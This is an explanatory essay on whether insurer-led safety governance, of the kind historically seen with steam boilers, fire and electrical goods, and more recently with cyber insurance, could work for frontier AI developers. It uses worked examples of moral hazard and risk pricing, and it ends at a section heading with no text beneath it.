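# Would the conditions that let insurers govern boiler, fire and product safety hold for AI?

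## What is insurer-led safety governance, and what does it depend on?

Insurer-led safety governance is the work insurers do to reduce harm, in addition to paying for it afterwards. An insurer may inspect a building before covering it, charge careless owners more than careful ones, write a safety standard and require customers to meet it, or refuse cover. From the nineteenth century on, insurers did these things for steam boilers, factories and electrical goods. Several legal scholars now want them to do the same for artificial intelligence, especially for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

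Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that push firms to be safer. Cristian Trout replies to them and defends insurer-led governance in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). Trout works for a start-up in the AI insurance market, though he did the research before he joined. Much of the disagreement is about insurance rather than AI, and an example with one factory and some arithmetic is enough to explain it.

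### One mill, one policy

Suppose a woman owns a cotton mill worth $100,000, and mills like hers have a 1% chance of burning down in any year. Her expected loss is $1,000 a year. An insurer offers to carry the risk for a premium, a fixed yearly payment. The premium has to cover the expected loss plus something extra for bad years, for the chance that the estimate is wrong, and for expenses (Biener and Eling, 2012, *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets*). If these extras come to $300, she pays $1,300. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to insure her, at what price and on what terms. If claims turn out as expected, the insurer's loss ratio (claims paid divided by premiums earned) is 1,000/1,300, or about 77%.

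The insurer can promise $100,000 in return for $1,300 because it covers many mills. With 1,000 mills it should expect ten fires a year, give or take about three. With 100,000 it should expect 1,000 fires, give or take about 31, so the typical swing shrinks from roughly 31% of the expected total to 3%. This is the law of large numbers, and it works here only if the mills burn independently. If they all stand on one street, a fire on a windy night can destroy them all. Losses that tend to hit many policyholders at once because they share a cause are called correlated losses, and insuring more mills on the same street does not smooth them.

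The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, here $100,000. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover, such as fire caused by war. The policy is first-party insurance because it covers the owner's own building. Liability insurance covers what she must pay to others she has harmed. If sparks from the mill burn a neighbour's warehouse, her liability insurer pays the neighbour only if she is legally responsible, however much the neighbour has lost.

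Suppose the mill has a night watchman who costs $600 a year, and that without him the chance of fire would double to 2%. An uninsured owner would keep him because he saves her $1,000 a year in expected losses. An owner with full cover, whose premium is the same either way, would save nothing by keeping him, so she would let him go. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else pays for the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) ties its size mainly to the policy limit, and the mill example is consistent with that. With a $30,000 limit, the owner would bear $70,000 of a total loss. The watchman would then save her $700 a year, which is more than his wage, so she would keep him.

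### Why an insurer would want fewer fires

Once an owner has paid her fire insurance premium for the year, the insurer keeps more money if fires don't happen, so it has a reason to prevent them. Over a longer period, competition provides some of the incentive. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in an article for the Cato Institute that an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals. Lower premiums also bring in people who could not afford cover before.

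Trout adds that large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it, and that steadier losses let an insurer hold less capital in reserve. Customers' willingness to take precautions also helps an insurer identify the good ones. The opposite problem is adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy.

Some scholars think insurers occasionally let risks grow to keep up demand for insurance, though others dispute this. Trout worries more that liability insurers may reduce their payouts through legal defence rather than accident prevention. If keeping evidence of negligence out of the record is cheaper than preventing the accident, an insurer can cut its own losses without reducing those of the people harmed.

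### The insurer's tools

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012), the longer law-review version of their argument, provides the standard list of what insurers can do about risk. The first item is risk-based pricing, which means charging each policyholder according to its own expected losses. Insurers estimate those losses from application forms, site surveys, the policyholder's past claims and pooled industry data. A mill with sprinklers therefore has a lower premium than one without. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare the premium to a tax equal to the harm an activity causes, because it shows the owner the cost of going without sprinklers but doesn't order her to install them.

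With a deductible, the policyholder pays the first part of any loss, perhaps $5,000. Trout argues that even small deductibles can change behaviour out of proportion to their size, while conceding that critics have a point when they object that a deductible is just a gap in coverage and hardly counts as regulation.

Insurers continue monitoring after they sell a policy. Car insurers, for example, offer discounts to drivers who let a device record their driving. Trout cites a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman in which the drivers who accepted were safer than average to begin with and became 30% safer still. The study is better evidence than most in this field because it separates monitoring's effect on how people drive from its tendency to attract safer drivers.

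An insurer can go further and make a precaution a condition of cover, or refuse to insure at all. It can also coach policyholders on safety. For example, pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill operator builds the site and disposes of waste, and product liability insurers review designs and warning labels.

Private safety codes matter most where a precaution benefits people who did not pay for it. Ben-Shahar and Logue's example is Lojack, a transmitter for tracing stolen cars. It also deters theft from other owners, so each owner has too little reason to buy one. Insurers often take 20% off the premium of those who do. The same reasoning applies to safety research. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models and publishes ratings, which no single driver would pay for. The insurers also lobbied for laws requiring airbags.

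Insurers use other tools after a loss. Adjusters investigate the claim, and the policy requires the owner to limit the damage where she reasonably can. If she lied on her application about the watchman, the insurer may cancel the policy and refuse to pay. Checking only applicants who later make a claim costs far less than checking everyone, and the prospect of a check keeps the others more honest. Claims departments also turn vague legal standards into blunt rules, such as a presumption that the rear driver is at fault in a rear-end collision.

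Not every insurer can use all of this. A health insurer rarely knows which power tools its customers own, so it cannot charge more for a dangerous saw. The saw-maker's liability insurer can, because it collects details of design, manufacture and sales. Ben-Shahar and Logue conclude that liability insurers are much better placed to make products safer. But their case rests largely on examples. Catherine Sharkey, who reviewed the article favorably for Jotwell in 2012, expected the insurer's role to vary considerably between lines of insurance and noted that some of the claims had not yet been tested empirically.

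### Prevention minus moral hazard

Insurance can reduce harm through insurers' efforts to prevent losses, but it can also increase harm through moral hazard, so its effect on safety depends on the balance. Trout calls the result a net regulatory effect when the reduction is larger than the increase. The comparison is with a world where the same people face the same laws and markets but have no insurance.

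Suppose that each fire at the mill also destroys $50,000 of neighbours' property, bringing the total harm to $150,000. The mill is the owner's only asset, so she cannot pay the neighbours after it burns. Economists call such a person judgment-proof. If she already has a watchman, sprinklers would cost another $600 a year and cut the yearly chance of fire from 1% to 0.5%. Without insurance, she does not buy them, because they reduce her own expected loss by only $500 a year. They reduce the total expected loss, including the neighbours', by $750 a year, which is more than they cost.

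Now an insurer covers the mill and the owner's liability to her neighbours. It may require the watchman and the sprinklers and send someone to check, or it may only send a yearly questionnaire that prompts a little tidying up.

| Situation | Chance of fire in a year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance; owner keeps the watchman | 1% | $1,500 |
| Insurance; insurer does nothing and the watchman goes | 2% | $3,000 |
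| Insurance; insurer requires and checks watchman and sprinklers | 0.5% | $750 |
| Insurance; insurer sends a questionnaire | 1.6% | $2,400 |

Moral hazard adds $1,500 a year of expected harm in either case. The insurer that inspects reduces expected harm by $2,250, for a net regulatory effect of $750 a year. The insurer that uses a questionnaire reduces it by only $600, which leaves the neighbourhood $900 a year worse off than with no insurance.

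The sprinklers help only because the owner could otherwise ignore her neighbours' losses. Trout argues more generally that insurers have nothing to correct if people already take the right amount of care. The reasons he gives for why they may not include judgment-proof firms, safety research whose benefits leak to competitors, the expectation of a government bailout, and overconfidence. He finds less room for insurers where the victims are a firm's own customers, since customers can take their business elsewhere. A judgment-proof owner, however, has little reason to buy liability cover for debts she could never pay, so she will probably buy it only if a law or a lender requires it.

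The questionnaire insurer may be doing well. If it charges 1.3 times expected claims, its premium is $3,120 and its loss ratio is the same 77% as before. The inspecting insurer charges $975 and earns a smaller margin in dollars. It should still win the customer, because its premium plus $1,200 for the watchman and sprinklers comes to $2,175, before any cost of inspections. But it wins only if its inspector can tell a working sprinkler from a broken one. Otherwise it cannot safely offer the lower price, and the mill stays dangerous and keeps its expensive policy.

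### What makes a risk insurable

Textbooks broadly agree that insurers want a risk to involve many similar exposures (things that might suffer the loss, such as mills) that are independent of one another. Losses should be accidental, and definite in time, place, amount and cause. The insurer should be able to calculate the chance of loss, and customers should be able to afford the resulting premium. A trade association's version, Independent Agent's *What Makes a Risk Insurable?*, lists seven such elements, including that losses not be catastrophic. Real risks seldom meet all the requirements. According to the textbook chapter *Ideal Requisites for Insurability*, private insurers cover many risks that meet a given requirement only in part or not at all, though no insurer can safely ignore the whole list.

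Researchers often use a longer list of nine criteria, published in 1982 by Baruch Berliner of the Swiss Reinsurance Company, which covers the size of losses, what the insurer can find out, price, public policy and law. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, applied it to generative AI and found the most serious problems in the largest possible loss, the average loss and the gap between what insurers and policyholders know. Berliner also required losses to be frequent. Biener and Eling replaced that requirement with a large pool of exposures, arguing that frequent losses cost so much to process that the premium can exceed the benefit. They are probably right about spreading risk, but insurers can learn little about what causes fires from a large pool that has none.

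Insurability also depends partly on the insurer, so the same mill may be insurable one year and uninsurable the next even if the mill hasn't changed. Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, observed that a company fixes its own limits of insurability when it sets its business policy. If a company has decided how large a chance of ruin it will accept, selecting risks better or buying more reinsurance (insurance for insurers) frees capacity to cover risks it used to turn away. The Society of Actuaries' *What is (re)Insurable?* mentions herd behaviour as another influence.

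None of this shows that an insurer can reduce the risk. An insurer with a century of weather records can price hail damage to crops but cannot prevent hail. Cyber insurance is a less obvious case of pricing a risk without reducing it. In his 2026 essay, Trout describes it as profitable overall and credits rough indicators such as a company's size and sector. He grants that premiums based only on such indicators do not reward precautions, but argues that they still restrain growth because they rise with the amount of risky activity. This effect is real but limited. A premium charged per loom would discourage the mill owner from adding looms without giving her a reason to install a sprinkler.

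An insurer that is to shrink a danger as well as carry it therefore needs more than the textbooks ask for. Seven conditions cover most of it:

1. Frequent and visible losses. Claims show an insurer which mills burn and whether sprinklers help. Trout disputes the need for frequency: he argues that large, rare losses push insurers to build causal risk models, which estimate losses from how failures happen when past claims are too few.
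2. Inspectable hazards. Someone the insurer sends must be able to see the danger, or a reliable sign of it, before the loss.
3. Codified safe practice. The insurer needs to know which precautions work, and in enough detail to write them into a policy.
4. A traceable cause. Investigators must be able to establish what went wrong and who answers for it, or the cost will not reach the party that could have prevented it.
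5. Accidental harm. Insurers cannot cover the owner's own arson, and an outsider who means harm can change tactics once the insurer has priced the old ones.
6. Bounded and independent losses. The worst case must be one the insurer can survive, and one policyholder's loss should not usually arrive with everyone else's.
7. Leverage over the policyholder. The owner must need the cover, perhaps because her bank will not lend without it. If she can bear the loss herself, or find a laxer insurer, she can ignore the inspector.

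## Did insurers really make boilers, buildings and products safer?

Boiler insurers have the best claim to have prevented accidents, and they kept unusually good records. In the 1850s, steam boilers in the United States exploded almost once every four days, according to the company history of HSB, which began as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Most people considered the explosions acts of God, but a discussion club of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, thought regular inspection could prevent them. Members of the club helped found the company in June 1866. Its insurance was meant to give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and to guarantee the quality of the inspection.

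The engineer William Fairbairn had already founded an association in Manchester in 1854 to inspect and supervise boilers. Hartford added a promise to pay a large sum if a boiler under its care exploded.

### How Hartford inspected a boiler

Zartman (1909), in *Yale Readings in Insurance*, reprinted an account of boiler inspection by A. D. Risteen, a Hartford employee. When an owner applied for cover, the company sent an inspector, who had the boiler cooled and crawled inside. He measured the plates, recorded the spacing of the rivets and answered up to 75 questions on a printed form. If a boiler was too small to enter, he filled it with water, pumped in a little more to strain it, and watched for leaks and bulges. A chief inspector then used the measurements to calculate how much pressure the boiler could safely carry. If either man found a dangerous fault, the company would not issue a policy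 until the owner had repaired it and the inspector had checked the repair.

After that, inspectors usually visited four times a year. They announced the full internal examination but made the other visits without warning, while the boiler was running. On one surprise visit to a cotton mill in Massachusetts, the inspector found nobody in the boiler room and heard steam escaping. He raked out the fire and shut the valve that connected the boiler to the others. Some brickwork had fallen, letting hot gases reach a part of the boiler with no water behind it, and the end plate was already bulging. Risteen thought the plate would probably have blown out within minutes.

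Inspectors mostly found ordinary neglect. They examined 1,030 boilers in January 1871 and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to a company report in Scientific American's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*. Forty safety valves carried too much weight. One engineer said he had cleaned his boiler three days earlier, but the inspector found sediment eight inches deep in it. Two engineers were drunk on duty and lost their jobs.

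Hartford relied more on refusing to insure doubtful boilers than on adjusting its prices. In its early days it charged more for older boilers and higher pressures, but by 1909 most customers paid the same rate, 1% of the insured sum for three years. Risteen insisted that no rate was high enough for a boiler of doubtful safety. Losses took about 10% of premiums, compared with 77% for the imaginary mill insurer. Another 10% was profit, and about 80% went on winning customers and inspecting their boilers. Risteen doesn't say how much of that 80% went on inspection, but a company with more than 200 inspectors must have spent a good deal on prevention.

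The company could not force an owner to make repairs, but it could cancel the policy. An owner who ignored an inspector's warning would also face heavy negligence lawsuits if the boiler then exploded.

### Whether explosions fell

Hartford also counted explosions across the country, recording 170 in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. From October 1867 to the end of 1908 it recorded 10,051 explosions and 10,884 deaths, or roughly 244 explosions and 264 deaths a year. That average is well above the 1880 count, so these totals don't show that explosions became less common during the company's first four decades. Industry was adding boilers throughout, so the risk per boiler may well have fallen. Hartford may also have got better at hearing about explosions.

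Boiler explosions did become rare later in the twentieth century, but by then many others besides insurers were working to prevent them. Massachusetts wrote detailed boiler rules in 1907, and the country's mechanical engineers published a national code in the next decade. Steelmakers supplied better plate, and trained engineers took over more of the boiler rooms. Factories also replaced their steam engines with electric motors, which would have reduced explosions even without inspections.

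Insurers influenced some of these causes, so it would be a mistake to credit insurers only with the improvement that the causes don't explain. According to HSB's history, "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers. If so, some of what looks like the engineers' achievement started with the insurer.

State inspection seems to have been weak at first. In an 1869 report in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, Hartford complained that state and city laws required only a water-pressure test, which does not reveal scale or internal corrosion. One of its inspectors had tapped a corroded plate with a hammer and broken through it. The company said it had found many similar cases in places with compulsory annual inspections. Hartford had an obvious interest in criticizing government inspection, but its technical complaint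 is plausible.

A more direct test would compare insured boilers with uninsured ones. In January 1871 the country had nine serious explosions, which killed 99 people, and none involved a boiler under Hartford's care. One month is too short to show much, but Risteen's figures allow a rough estimate over a longer period. Customers paid one three-hundredth of the insured sum each year, and a tenth of that went on losses, so annual losses were about one three-thousandth of the insured sum. If each explosion used up the whole policy, that means one explosion a year for every 3,000 insured boilers, and the rate would be higher if the typical explosion did less damage. Hartford's national totals do not give a comparable rate for uninsured boilers.

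Even with that rate, the comparison would mislead, because Hartford chose which boilers to insure. Suppose a district has 900 sound boilers, each with a 0.1% chance of exploding in a year, and 100 bad ones, each with a 2% chance. If an insurer accepts only the sound ones, uninsured boilers explode twenty times as often as insured ones, but the district still expects 2.9 explosions a year, as it did before the insurer arrived. Now suppose that being refused persuades the owners of 50 bad boilers to fix them and buy cover. The district then expects only about two explosions a year, but uninsured boilers still explode twenty times as often. Because of this selection problem, the gap between the two groups can't show whether the insurer has prevented a third of the explosions or none.

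The effect of inspections depends on how many owners repaired or replaced a boiler because an inspector told them to. Risteen says that owners almost always paid attention, and that most owners of the 19,700 boilers Hartford had condemned by 1909 had no idea of the danger. He was defending his employer, but it is easy to believe that owners listened, since a cracked plate threatened their mills and workers as well as the insurer's money. Hartford very probably prevented explosions, though nobody can say how many.

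Inspection also had limited reach, because the premium on a small policy for a single isolated boiler did not cover the cost of the inspector's journey. Woodworking mills, many of them presumably small and remote, had 47 of the 170 boiler explosions in 1880, more than any other class of business.

### Fire brigades, factory mutuals and sprinklers

Fire insurers began by putting fires out. Nicholas Barbon started insuring London houses in 1667, the year after the Great Fire. He and other early insurers fixed metal plates to the buildings they covered and hired men to fight fires there. By 1808 London's insurers had fifty fire engines. They had united their brigades by 1833 and handed them to the city in 1866, according to a history in Zartman's collection.

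Some New England manufacturers insured one another. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, failed to get a lower premium for the precautions he had taken, so he and other manufacturers set up a mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders. More of these factory mutuals followed. They inspected their members' mills and returned unspent premiums. Each member therefore helped to pay for the others' carelessness, and had a reason to support strict inspection even when it was a nuisance to him.

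The mutuals also pressed members to install automatic sprinklers, which came into use in American mills in the 1870s and 1880s. In a typical early design, heat melted a soldered joint and released water over the fire, so the sprinkler worked even if the watchman was asleep.

Other fire insurers relied more on price, and many came to use schedule rating. The insurer starts from a base rate for a type of building, adds a charge for each fault, such as an open stairwell, and gives a discount for each protection, such as sprinklers. The owner can see how much each improvement would save. A fire insurer using a schedule will still cover a bad building if the owner pays enough, which Hartford would not do for a bad boiler.

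Insurers also had a commercial reason to agree on rates. *Regulating American Industries* (Schneiberg and Bartley, 2001) treats the private associations that fire insurers built in the nineteenth century as attempts to control the market. State rate regulation later ratified and enforced these associations. A shared rate schedule can lower the rate for a building with sprinklers and also stop insurers from undercutting one another, so the spread of such schedules is weak evidence that insurers mainly wanted to reduce fires.

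Insurers' contribution to any fall in fire losses is even harder to determine. The mutuals preferred well-run mills, so their loss records have the same selection problem as Hartford's. Over the same decades, cities built waterworks and hired professional firemen, builders used more fire-resistant materials, and electric light replaced open flames. Total losses also jump whenever a single fire burns through a whole city district.

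Sprinklers are the best evidence that insurers improved safety, because anyone can see whether a sprinkler has put out a fire. Insurers did not invent sprinklers, but they got them into mills sooner than the owners would have on their own. A simple count of fires does not measure that effect.

Comparing insured with uninsured buildings can also understate what insurers did. In a Cato Institute article, Ben-Shahar and Logue write that the insurance industry developed many fire-prevention standards and building codes, which builders, courts and lawmakers later accepted. Such codes also protect uninsured buildings, so they would reduce the difference in safety between the two groups while making both safer.

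### Testing electrical goods

By the 1890s policyholders were filling their buildings with electrical wiring, and fire insurers did not know how dangerous it was. The Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, a testing laboratory backed by fire underwriters, began work in 1894. It later became Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark now appears on billions of products.

Inspectors had to visit every boiler because each one wore out differently, but a laboratory can test one lamp and report on every lamp of the same design. Once insurers prefer tested equipment, a manufacturer has a reason to submit its products for testing even if it has never bought a policy from them.

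These insurers sold first-party insurance on buildings, not liability insurance to lamp makers. Ben-Shahar and Logue's doubts about health insurers and product safety apply less well here, because fire insurers could inspect the buildings and share the cost of a laboratory.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the laboratory was trustworthy because the underwriters who backed it lost money whenever it passed something that burned a building down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks the arrangement still works despite the apparent conflict of interest, because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt and so want it properly tested. He tells this story to support compulsory insurance, and he gives no figures for electrical fires before and after testing began, so his account doesn't establish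 how many fires the testing prevented.

### How much carelessness does insurance cause first?

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think people have concluded too much from examples like these. Trout uses their term, the "regulation thesis", for the claim that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers take steps against moral hazard, but argue that these steps seldom do more than offset it. If a mill owner dismisses her watchman because she is insured, and her insurer makes her rehire him, the mill is only as safe as it was before she bought insurance.

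The critics make an exception for some niche and mutual insurers. Hartford was a niche insurer and the New England companies were mutuals, so the best historical cases may be poor guides to how an ordinary liability insurer will behave. Trout lists the critics' other complaints, including that insurers underprice risks to win market share and encourage box-ticking.

Ben-Shahar and Logue take the opposite view, partly because they think insurers often know better than their customers which precautions are worth the money. They also cite some direct evidence from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees regardless of fault. These insurers have long adjusted each employer's premium to its injury record, and Ben-Shahar and Logue report that this has improved safety, especially at larger firms. Most of their other examples show insurers requiring or encouraging precautions.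 Abraham and Schwarcz don't deny that this happens, so more such examples will not settle the dispute.

Insurers probably did make boilers safer. Risteen called moral hazard negligible, because men sometimes burn their own property for the insurance but hardly ever blow up their own boilers. He was thinking of deliberate destruction, and an insured owner might still have hired a cheaper, less attentive engineer. But owners still had reason to be careful, because an explosion could stop the mill and kill them or people they knew, and no policy made up for that. If insurance made owners only slightly more careless, that carelessness offset little of the safety gained from inspections.

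### Evidence from drivers and fuel tanks

Modern researchers can get better evidence than Hartford's totals, because changes in the law sometimes give people different insurance for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) comes closest to comparing insurance with no insurance. It covers the fifty American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. These laws led some drivers to buy insurance they would otherwise have gone without. Cohen and Dehejia used that change to separate the effect of insurance from other differences between states, a technique called instrumental variables.

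They found that traffic deaths rose as the share of uninsured drivers fell, and that no-fault laws, which limit the right to sue a careless driver, raised deaths by about 6%. This is good evidence for the critics, but the insurance finding applies to people who bought insurance only because the law made them, and they may not resemble other drivers. By contrast, an earlier study by Richard Derrig and colleagues found no significant effect of compulsory insurance on the death rate.

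The evidence from underground fuel tanks is more favourable to insurers. Federal rules of 1988 required petrol stations to show that they could pay for leaks, through private insurance or a state fund. Michigan and neighbouring Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged every station the same price, however leaky its tanks were. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois rescued its fund with a higher petrol tax, while Michigan closed its fund, so station owners there had to buy private policies priced according to risk.

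*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) followed individual stations over 14 years. After Michigan ended its fund, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to surrounding states that kept theirs. The paper estimates that this avoided more than 3,000 leaks in eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up. Owners had closed or replaced leak-prone tanks to get lower premiums.

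Selection is unlikely to explain the result, because a subsidised state fund was the better deal for careful and careless owners alike. Nearly all owners used a state fund where one existed, and no Michigan owner could use one after the state closed its fund. New federal standards were making tanks safer in all these states, but comparing Michigan with its neighbours accounts for that. Owners also had a reason not to hide leaks, since failing to report one carried a penalty of $11,000 a day.

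The study shows that risk-based pricing works much better than a flat price. It does not show that either is safer than no insurance, because the owners were insured both before and after the change. In the cotton mill example, this is like comparing an insurer that inspects with one that does nothing.

Jin and Vasserman's driving study, *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), which Trout cites, has the same limit. It used records of more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. Some new customers of a large insurer agreed to plug in a device that recorded mileage, speed, night driving and hard braking for up to six months. Jin and Vasserman compared each monitored driver's claims during and after monitoring, and used unmonitored drivers to allow for changes that would have happened anyway. Monitored drivers became 30% safer, which accounted for 64% of the difference in risk between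 them and unmonitored drivers. Most of the rest came from safer drivers choosing to take part.

The result fits with the rise in deaths that Cohen and Dehejia found. A driver has little reason to brake gently if her insurer knows only her age, car and past accidents, but she has good reason to if a device in the car monitors her driving. Few customers accepted the device, though. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver disliked being monitored as much as losing $93, so the insurer had to offer large discounts to persuade people.

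## How did insurers fare with cyberattacks?

Cyber insurance covers what a business loses when someone steals its data or shuts down its computers. It is the nearest modern comparison for AI, because insurers entered this market without most of the conditions that had helped Hartford's inspectors. Companies hid many of their losses, nobody knew which precautions worked best, and attackers caused the harm deliberately. The market still grew and was profitable in most years. Schwarcz, Wolff and Trout disagree about whether it made computers safer.

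### From lawsuits to cyber policies

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces the cyber insurance market to a 2002 California law that made companies report thefts of residents' personal data. People who learned that a company had lost their data could sue it, and insurers began selling cover for the lawsuits. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute found that a company with a data breach spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people.

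By 2012 the American government hoped that cyber insurance would improve security as well as help with legal bills. That October the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to make the cyber insurance market grow. The government hoped insurers would learn from past claims which security tools worked and give discounts to customers who installed them, as fire insurers did for sprinklers. It also hoped insurers would keep up with attackers better than a regulator could, because they rewrote their policies every year.

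Schwarcz and Wolff argue that almost none of this happened with cyberattacks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) gives their fullest explanation. The first reason is that companies kept quiet about attacks, which were often easier to hide than a boiler explosion. Except for thefts of personal data, American companies mostly had no duty to report attacks, and reporting one could damage their reputation or get them sued. Insurers slowly built up their own claims records, but attackers changed their methods as companies improved their defences, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones.

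### Questionnaires instead of inspections

Insurers also struggled to judge how well a customer had protected itself. They relied mainly on long questionnaires, which asked things like whether the company encrypted its data or regularly updated its software. Even truthful answers could mislead, because a company might encrypt its data badly, or use multi-factor authentication (which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password) but forget to turn it on for some old accounts. Hartford also used a long form, but its own inspector filled it in instead of the customer.

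A cyber insurer could hire technical experts to do something similar. But according to Schwarcz and Wolff, customers and brokers pressed for quick, undemanding checks, and many insurers kept the questionnaires for fear of losing business. Competition favoured the mill insurer that inspected, because its customers paid less overall, but it seems to have discouraged inspection in cyber insurance, perhaps because a thorough check cost more and customers saw little reward for passing it.

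Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies of the same size in the same industry. Half use multi-factor authentication, and each has a 1% chance a year of suffering an attack that costs $1 million. The other half rely on passwords alone, and each has a 5% chance. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges every company $60,000. It expects 30 attacks and $30 million in claims, against $60 million in premiums. Its loss ratio is therefore 50%, within the 40% to 60% that Trout gives as the usual target.

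Suppose one of the companies with only passwords could add multi-factor authentication for $30,000 a year. Without insurance it would do so, because its expected losses would fall by $40,000. With full insurance at a flat price, it would save nothing by adding it. If the insurer could price each company's risk and keep the same 50% loss ratio, the company's premium would fall from $100,000 to $20,000, and it would want the extra protection. Real companies have other reasons to be careful, including deductibles and the fear of losing customers, but a flat premium doesn't give them another.

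### Which precautions worked?

Even an insurer that inspected carefully needed to know which protections to look for. Many required familiar ones such as encryption and firewalls, but Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers often lacked good evidence about which helped most. Their claims records should have supplied this evidence, but did not always list the protections a company had in place when it was attacked.

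Lawyers were partly responsible for these gaps. A business that suspects an attack now often calls a lawyer before it calls a security firm or its insurer, according to Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022), in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response*. The lawyer, sometimes called a breach coach, then runs the whole response. Insurers often supply these lawyers, whose job includes keeping the investigation confidential so that people suing the company can't use its findings as evidence. The safest way to do that may be to write as little as possible.

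After data on 100 million Capital One customers was stolen in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to give the people suing it the report by its outside investigators. In response, lawyers tried harder to limit written reports and recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by the same three scholars, draws on their interviews with lawyers, investigators and insurers. Some lawyers said they tried to keep even routine risk assessments from showing glaring weaknesses, such as problems marked in red, according to FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*.

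This secrecy is a serious problem for insurer-led governance, because insurers may be paying for it. Hartford counted explosions across the country and published its inspectors' findings. A cyber insurer that helps a customer avoid writing down what went wrong loses information that could prevent the next attack. Trout shares this worry and thinks only laws that force disclosure and assign liability more clearly will fix it.

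### The ransomware losses

Insurers' ignorance of cyber risk led to losses when ransomware spread. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It could badly harm businesses that had little to fear from a data-breach lawsuit, such as a factory that kept few customer records but needed computers to run its production line. In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced an unexpected surge of claims, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

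Trout dates the worst loss ratios to 2020 and 2021 and mostly blames the pandemic. Staff suddenly began working from home on poorly protected systems, and criminals imitated public health notices to trick frightened people. He attributes the losses to a failure to foresee a pandemic rather than a failure to price cyberattacks. The pandemic surely made things worse, but if Schwarcz and Wolff are right that the surge began in 2019, the pandemic can't be the whole explanation. Insurers had also based their prices on a period when ransomware was less common, so they would have been exposed to any sudden change in how criminals worked.

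Loss ratios later returned to their earlier levels, which shows that insurers recovered but not that their customers became safer. Suppose the chance of an attack doubles for all 1,000 companies in the example. The insurer can get back to a 50% loss ratio by doubling its price, or by requiring every customer to use multi-factor authentication and then lowering its price.

| Situation | Attacks a year | Claims | Premium per company | Loss ratio |
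|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 30 | $30 million | $60,000 | 50% |
| Attacks double | 60 | $60 million | $60,000 | 100% |
| Insurer doubles its price | 60 | $60 million | $120,000 | 50% |
| Insurer requires multi-factor authentication | 20 | $20 million | $40,000 | 50% |

Trout says insurers came to agree on requiring certain protections, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that watches laptops and servers for signs of a break-in. He also reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from the big cloud companies that already hold much of the information insurers need. Continuous scanning is much more like Hartford's surprise visits than a yearly questionnaire is. In late 2025, Schwarcz and Wolff still described questionnaires as the usual method, so the change has probably not reached every insurer.

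### Did the new requirements prevent attacks?

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) found that multi-factor authentication made Microsoft business accounts much safer. The accounts studied had all shown suspicious activity, and some of their passwords had already leaked. A dedicated phone app protected them better than codes sent by text message. It is therefore useful for insurers to require multi-factor authentication, and it would be better still to specify the app.

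But Meyer and colleagues studied individual accounts, while an insurer's claims come from whole companies, where an attacker may need only one forgotten account without the extra protection. Some customers would also have adopted that protection without pressure from insurers, so insurers can't take credit for all the attacks it stops. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits nervous insurers with making it standard across industry, but she offers no data to separate their influence from other changes at the time. For example, government regulation became more active after a cyberattack on a major American oil pipeline, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

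Trout says that premiums and loss ratios have both returned to their pre-pandemic levels. If the same amount of cover costs what it did then, and insurers pay out the same share of premiums, claims for that amount of cover must have fallen from their peak. New protections may have caused the fall, but so might a lull in attacks or policies that now cover less.

A fair test would resemble the study of Michigan's fuel tanks. Some companies would come under a new requirement for reasons unrelated to their own security, and could then be compared with companies that did not. The requirements plausibly prevented some attacks, but without such a comparison it is unclear whether their overall effect was large or small.

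### A profitable market with weak incentives

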